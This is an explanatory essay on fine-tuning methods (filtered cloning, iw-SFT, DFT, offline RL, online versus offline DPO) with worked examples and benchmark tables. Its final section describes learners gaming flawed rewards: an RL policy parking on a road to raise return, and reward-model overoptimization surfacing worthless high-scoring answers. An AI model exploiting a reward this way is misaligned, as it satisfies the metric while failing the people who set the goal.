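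Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The policy that produced the data chose each a third of the time, so A and B are equally common among the successes.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B and C | Log loss | Lower bound | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Spread out | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
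| Concentrated | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 2.65 | −0.37 | 0.995 |

The spread-out policy has the lower cloning loss, although the concentrated one answers correctly more often. The bound for the concentrated policy is valid but uninformative, because returns can't be negative here. If the network can learn to assign probability 1/2 to each of A and B, cloning with enough data will produce that policy, which has a return of 1. Minimizing the log loss leads to the wrong policy only when training can't reach the best one.

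Cloning only successes can also fall short of the best possible return, even with unlimited data and a perfect learner, if some successes are due to luck. In Qin and Springenberg's example, pulling a machine's right arm always gives a reward of 1, and pulling its left arm does so half the time. A policy that picks at random averages 0.75. Two-thirds of its successes come from the right arm, so a policy cloned from them pulls the right arm two-thirds of the time and averages 0.83. It never learns to avoid the left arm because filtering removed the failures.

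Collecting new data fixes this. If the clone plays again and trains only on its new successes, its odds of choosing the left arm halve each round. After five rounds, it pulls the left arm 3 percent of the time and earns 0.985. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) summarize this idea in their title, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

Dropping the failures also keeps training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that the log loss on successes can't fall below zero, because no probability can exceed 1. But if training also lowers the probabilities of recorded failures, the objective can keep improving without limit as those probabilities approach zero, which can ruin the model.

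### Reweighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg's method, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), tightens the bound by giving each successful episode a weight of q(τ)/P_b(τ), where q is a slightly older copy of the learner. In the two-armed example, the weights have the same effect as playing again. Once the policy pulls the right arm more often than the other, the recorded right-arm successes get more weight, and training continues to shift the policy until it always pulls the right arm.

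The same feedback also amplifies chance differences in the data. Suppose actions A and B are equally good, but A appears 11 times in the data and B 9 times. Each round multiplies the odds of A by 11/9, so after 20 rounds the policy chooses A 98 percent of the time. Qin and Springenberg limit this effect by clipping and smoothing the weights.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 66.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after fine-tuning with iw-SFT on 1,000 worked solutions. It scored 56.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The difference is three questions out of 30, which could be chance. The gain on GPQA Diamond, a science test, was smaller, from 60.6 to 64.1 percent.

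They also used a simulated robot arm that has to operate several items in a kitchen. A policy cloned from mixed recordings scored 37.0. Further cloning on a small set of good recordings raised the score to 45.6, sampling those recordings in proportion to their quality raised it to 58.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 61.8. The last gain is smaller than the variation between training runs, so most of the benefit came from using the quality scores.

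Wu and colleagues change the weights more simply. Their dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability, p. Since p · ∇log p equals ∇p, this raises the average probability of the recorded tokens instead of their average log probability. In the example with answers A, B and C, the average probability of a recorded answer is 0.45 for the spread-out policy and 0.4975 for the concentrated one. This measure ranks the policies correctly because the return is exactly twice the average probability. DFT largely ignores tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. For a token with a probability of 1 percent, its gradient is about a hundredth of cloning's.

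Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked math problems and averaged their accuracy over five tests:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was largest for the models that were already strongest at mathematics, as one would expect from a method that strengthens outputs to which a model already assigns high probability. On math olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9 to 12.6 percent, while DFT raised it to 27.1 percent.

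An independent test found the same advantage in mathematics but not in medicine. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics:

| Method | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.4% | 31.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
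| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| Anchored fine-tuning | 42.0% | 40.0% | 28.8% | 30.5% |

Training with DFT on 10,000 medical examples made the model worse than it was before. Facts that are new to the model start with a low probability, so DFT gives them little weight and the model barely learns them. Zhu and colleagues emphasize a second cause, a feedback loop. Tokens that become likelier get more weight, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data while the model drifts away from its starting point.

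As a remedy, anchored fine-tuning adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the original model and the new one. The penalty did little for ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit comes from combining it with DFT's weights. Anchored fine-tuning did best in most comparisons, though with 30,000 math examples it was no better than DFT.

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested DFT on synthetic tasks with controlled difficulty. DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning when the examples were too hard for the amount of data available, but it fit very complex data poorly. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reran iw-SFT as a baseline and found that it trained much like the paper's own method but had lower final performance.

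### How imitating successes can lower return

Some methods relabel failures instead of discarding them. A robot that tries to reach one place and ends up in another has still demonstrated how to reach the second place. The learner labels each recorded action with an outcome it led to, then learns to imitate that action when that outcome is the goal. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, call this outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning and prove that it can make a policy worse.

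Suppose a delivery van is sent to the harbour on half its trips and to the station on the other half. The coast road always leads to the harbour. The town road is equally likely to lead to the harbour or the station, depending on which streets are closed. The van starts with the best policy for each destination. It takes the coast road when sent to the harbour and the town road when sent to the station.

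After 100 trips, the van has reached the harbour 50 times by the coast road and 25 times by the town road, on trips whose goal was the station. Relabelling turns these 25 failures into examples of how to reach the harbour. The new policy takes the town road on a third of its harbour trips, so their success rate falls from 100 to 83 percent. If the van repeatedly collects data with its latest policy and retrains, the rate falls to 75 percent, then 70, then 67, and continues towards 50 percent.

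Eysenbach and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the method into two steps. With e as the desired outcome, the new policy is

π_new(a | s, e) ∝ Q(s, a, e) · b(a | s)

where b(a | s) is how often the van took action a in state s for *any* destination, and Q(s, a, e) measures how likely that action was to lead to e. Multiplying by Q improves the policy. But the method first averages the policies for all the destinations into b, and this can lose more than the second step gains. A larger network or more data wouldn't help, because the error is in what the method is trying to learn.

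Their correction trains a second network to predict the average policy, divides by that prediction, and multiplies by the old policy for the desired outcome. With this correction, the van in the example keeps taking the coast road to the harbour. Someone who cares about only one outcome can instead pursue only that outcome while collecting data, so there is nothing to average. This is why the repeated filtering in the two-armed example works.

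The correction improved results by a median of only 3 percent on an existing set of goal-reaching tasks. The median improvement was 149 percent when Eysenbach and colleagues made some actions much more common than others in the data, and 62 percent when the goals were unevenly distributed. The existing tasks may therefore have hidden the problem because their data happen to be balanced.

### Offline reinforcement learning or cloning

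Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a better policy than the one that produced the log. Many methods learn Q values much as fitted Q evaluation does, but assume the learner will take the next action with the highest estimated value rather than follow a given policy. The highest of many estimates is often an overestimate, so these methods also avoid or penalise actions that are rare in the log.

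In the driving example, rewards can make poor data more useful than good data. Suppose the recorded drivers drift onto the shoulder once in 100 decisions, and from there steer back half the time and into the ditch half the time. They earn about 79 points out of 100, and a perfect clone of them earns the same. An offline reinforcement learner can learn from the rewards that steering back keeps the remaining points and steering into the ditch loses them. It can then earn the full 100, compared with 64 for the policy cloned from perfect drivers.

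*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) shows that a policy trained with offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can outperform one cloned from an expert, especially on long tasks. It also shows that offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning when both methods learn from expert data.

With expert data, the advantage of training on return depends on critical states, where most actions lose a lot of return. On an empty road, many steering angles are equally good, and only the junction requires one particular action. The learner can use values to identify where precision matters, while cloning has to reproduce the expert's steering everywhere. But as with fitted Q evaluation, the learner has nothing to compare if every recorded episode contains the same actions and the same reward.

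Qin and Springenberg reprint results for cloning and for two offline reinforcement learning methods, IQL and CQL, on simulated robots. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Data | Robot | Cloning, all episodes | Cloning, best 10% | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 40.6 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Mixed quality | Hopper | 18.1 | 75.9 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Mixed quality | Walker2d | 26.0 | 62.5 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
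| Expert | HalfCheetah | 55.2 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 91.6 |
| Expert | Hopper | 52.5 | 110.9 | 91.5 | 105.4 |
| Expert | Walker2d | 107.5 | 109.0 | 109.6 | 108.8 |

Offline reinforcement learning performed best on all the mixed-quality data. On expert data, cloning the best tenth of the episodes did as well or better. This cloning also uses the reward, but only to choose episodes. It can't combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another, which matters less when whole episodes are already good.

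Cloning is also safer when the rewards are missing or unreliable. The same is true when the rewards are misleading because the expert knew something that isn't in the log, like the driver who heard on the radio which road was blocked.

### Why practice helps when it adds no information

Many language models learn from human preferences. People compare two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why this works better than training the language model directly on the comparisons. This is puzzling because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, and the language model's own answers add none.

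They begin by proving that, in an ideal case, the detour through a reward model makes no difference. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the functions log P_π̂(y), where π̂ is a policy the language model could learn and y is an answer. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for random choices then maximises

E_{y∼π} [ log P_π̂(y) − log P_π(y) ]

This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so its maximum is at π = π̂. Training directly on the comparisons would have found the same π̂.

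They then tested whether the two routes are equal in practice by training models to summarize online posts. Both routes used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a starting model. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. Online DPO sampled 25 summaries per post from the model, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. The reward model had the same architecture and starting point as the offline DPO model and was trained on the same comparisons. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO still won clearly, and a round of online DPO improved models that had already finished offline DPO.

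Swamy and colleagues weighed five explanations before proposing their own:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it as the full explanation |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers are more informative | The labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons |
| Online training stays closer to the starting model | Both methods used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| More samples make the optimization easier | Nearly tripling the prompts hardly helped |
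| Reward models learn from more varied data | The gain remained when all the comparisons came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also better on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

Their explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to pick the right direction at every junction. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn. Once the reward model has learned it, reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are good according to some simple rule, while direct training searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but behave badly elsewhere. The advantage in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result about adversarial imitation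 also came from a smaller set of candidate policies.

If this explanation is right, online training shouldn't help when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, where online DPO improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. They then replaced the preferences with a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human-written summary. Judging by that score requires the human summary, and a model that had it could simply write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement in this second test.

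The two-word test is ambiguous because a short answer also leaves less room for errors to compound. The word-matching test keeps answers at full length, so it is better evidence. In another test, a reward model much smaller than the language model chose between answers about as well as one the same size as the language model, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. All the tests use one kind of task and fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to refute their explanation.

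Other theoretical work favours learning to judge solutions over imitating them. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a result by Setlur and colleagues for experts who solve the same problem in different ways. With n demonstrations, the return gap from imitation shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while the gap from learning a verifier shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Foster and colleagues found the same 1/√n rate for imitating experts who act at random. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that demonstrations can be enough to train a verifier that improves a weak model, under the strict condition that each problem has only a few correct solutions and the demonstrations include them all.

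*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (November 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of the training objective from that of the data. After one model was trained with reinforcement learning, a fresh copy of the original model trained on every answer the first had written during that training, right or wrong. The copy trained on the answers in their original order, with the ordinary log loss, one update per batch and no rewards. The copy followed the first model's learning curve and ended with about the same chance of solving a problem within a given number of attempts.

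On average, training on the first batch doesn't change the copy, because the answers come from an identical model. The second batch comes from a slightly better model, and training on it moves the copy toward that model. The copy's improvement still depends on the reward, which determined how the first model changed between batches. Cloning can therefore reproduce improvements made by reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that cloning could have produced them without it.

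Qin and Springenberg list 2024 AIME scores that fit this reading. DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.8 percent, while a smaller model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, mostly R1's solutions, scored 72.6 percent.

### Online and offline training compared

Other studies confirm that it helps to train on the model's current answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), online DPO had a 56.6 percent higher win rate than offline DPO on one instruction-following test and a 45.6 percent higher score on another. A semi-online version, which let the model's answers become several updates old before replacing them, did about as well as the fully online version. So the answers don't have to come from exactly the current policy, which makes training easier to organize.

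The advantage of online training may shrink as models get larger. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge which of several programs is correct. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, beat offline DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 6.7 points at 14 billion. At the larger size, offline DPO matched a partly online version of GRPO at less than a quarter of the cost.

In both studies, the offline method also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, so neither study measures the advantage over plain cloning. The experiments by Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring it. When they used rewards to select the training data, DFT matched or beat two online reinforcement learning methods on math problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DFT does best with models like this one, which is small and has had a lot of mathematical training.

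Developers commonly start with cloning and then use reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents first learn from recorded runs that a program has verified as successful. When they stop improving, they practise in real software, with a reward from a separate program that checks the result of each task.

### Exploration and noise

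Language models face the same exploration problem as the learner in the 50-state corridor, and this problem is the main reason for starting with cloning. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the learning signal from successes shrinks as the probability of success falls. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts per update, more than 98 percent of updates contain no successful attempt.

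Even when successes are frequent, the final result gives little information about any one choice. Suppose that using one word instead of another early in an answer raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent. By the formula for comparing two policies, detecting the difference reliably would take about 39,000 attempts with each word. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to settle each choice separately, but it credits or blames every word in an answer for the same final result, so it has to average over many answers to find which words mattered. A demonstration directly shows which word the expert chose at each step.

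### Rewards that stand in for the real goal

If the reward is flawed, so is the return used in training. A cloned policy is unlikely to exploit the toy driving reward by parking on the road, because no expert parks there, but a reinforcement learner that tries stopping will learn that it increases the return.

One way to avoid writing a reward is to give a point whenever the learner takes the action in the demonstration, but this brings back a weakness of the imitation loss. *GUI-Libra* (2026) analyses such rewards for agents that operate apps and websites, where several clicks may be equally valid. Let M be how often the policy matches the demonstrated action, and η the probability it gives to other valid actions. If C measures how much more often the policy visits a state than the demonstrations do, its success rate is at least

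1 − T · C · (1 − M − η)

With 10 decisions and C = 1, a policy that matches the demonstrated action 90 percent of the time and chooses another valid action 8 percent of the time succeeds in at least 80 percent of tasks. But the reward depends only on M. If the policy switches from the demonstrated action to an equally good one, it performs just as well but gets less reward, so training discourages the switch.

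A learned reward model has a different weakness, which is that it gives some bad answers high scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest score. A developer who samples 25 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will get a worthless answer 2.5 percent of the time. With 1,000 samples, this rises to 63 percent. Reinforcement learning can raise it further, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common in the next batch. Swamy and colleagues mention this problem, known as overoptimization, as a reason to doubt that reward models work well on unfamiliar answers.

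The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref, which has typically learned by cloning. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence from π_ref, and the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the worthless answer scores one point more than all the others. Its probability rises from 0.1 percent to 96 percent with β = 0.1, but only to 0.7 percent with β = 0.5. The penalty would have the same effect if the rare answer were a brilliant solution, so the model with β = 0.5 would still give it only 0.7 percent of the time.
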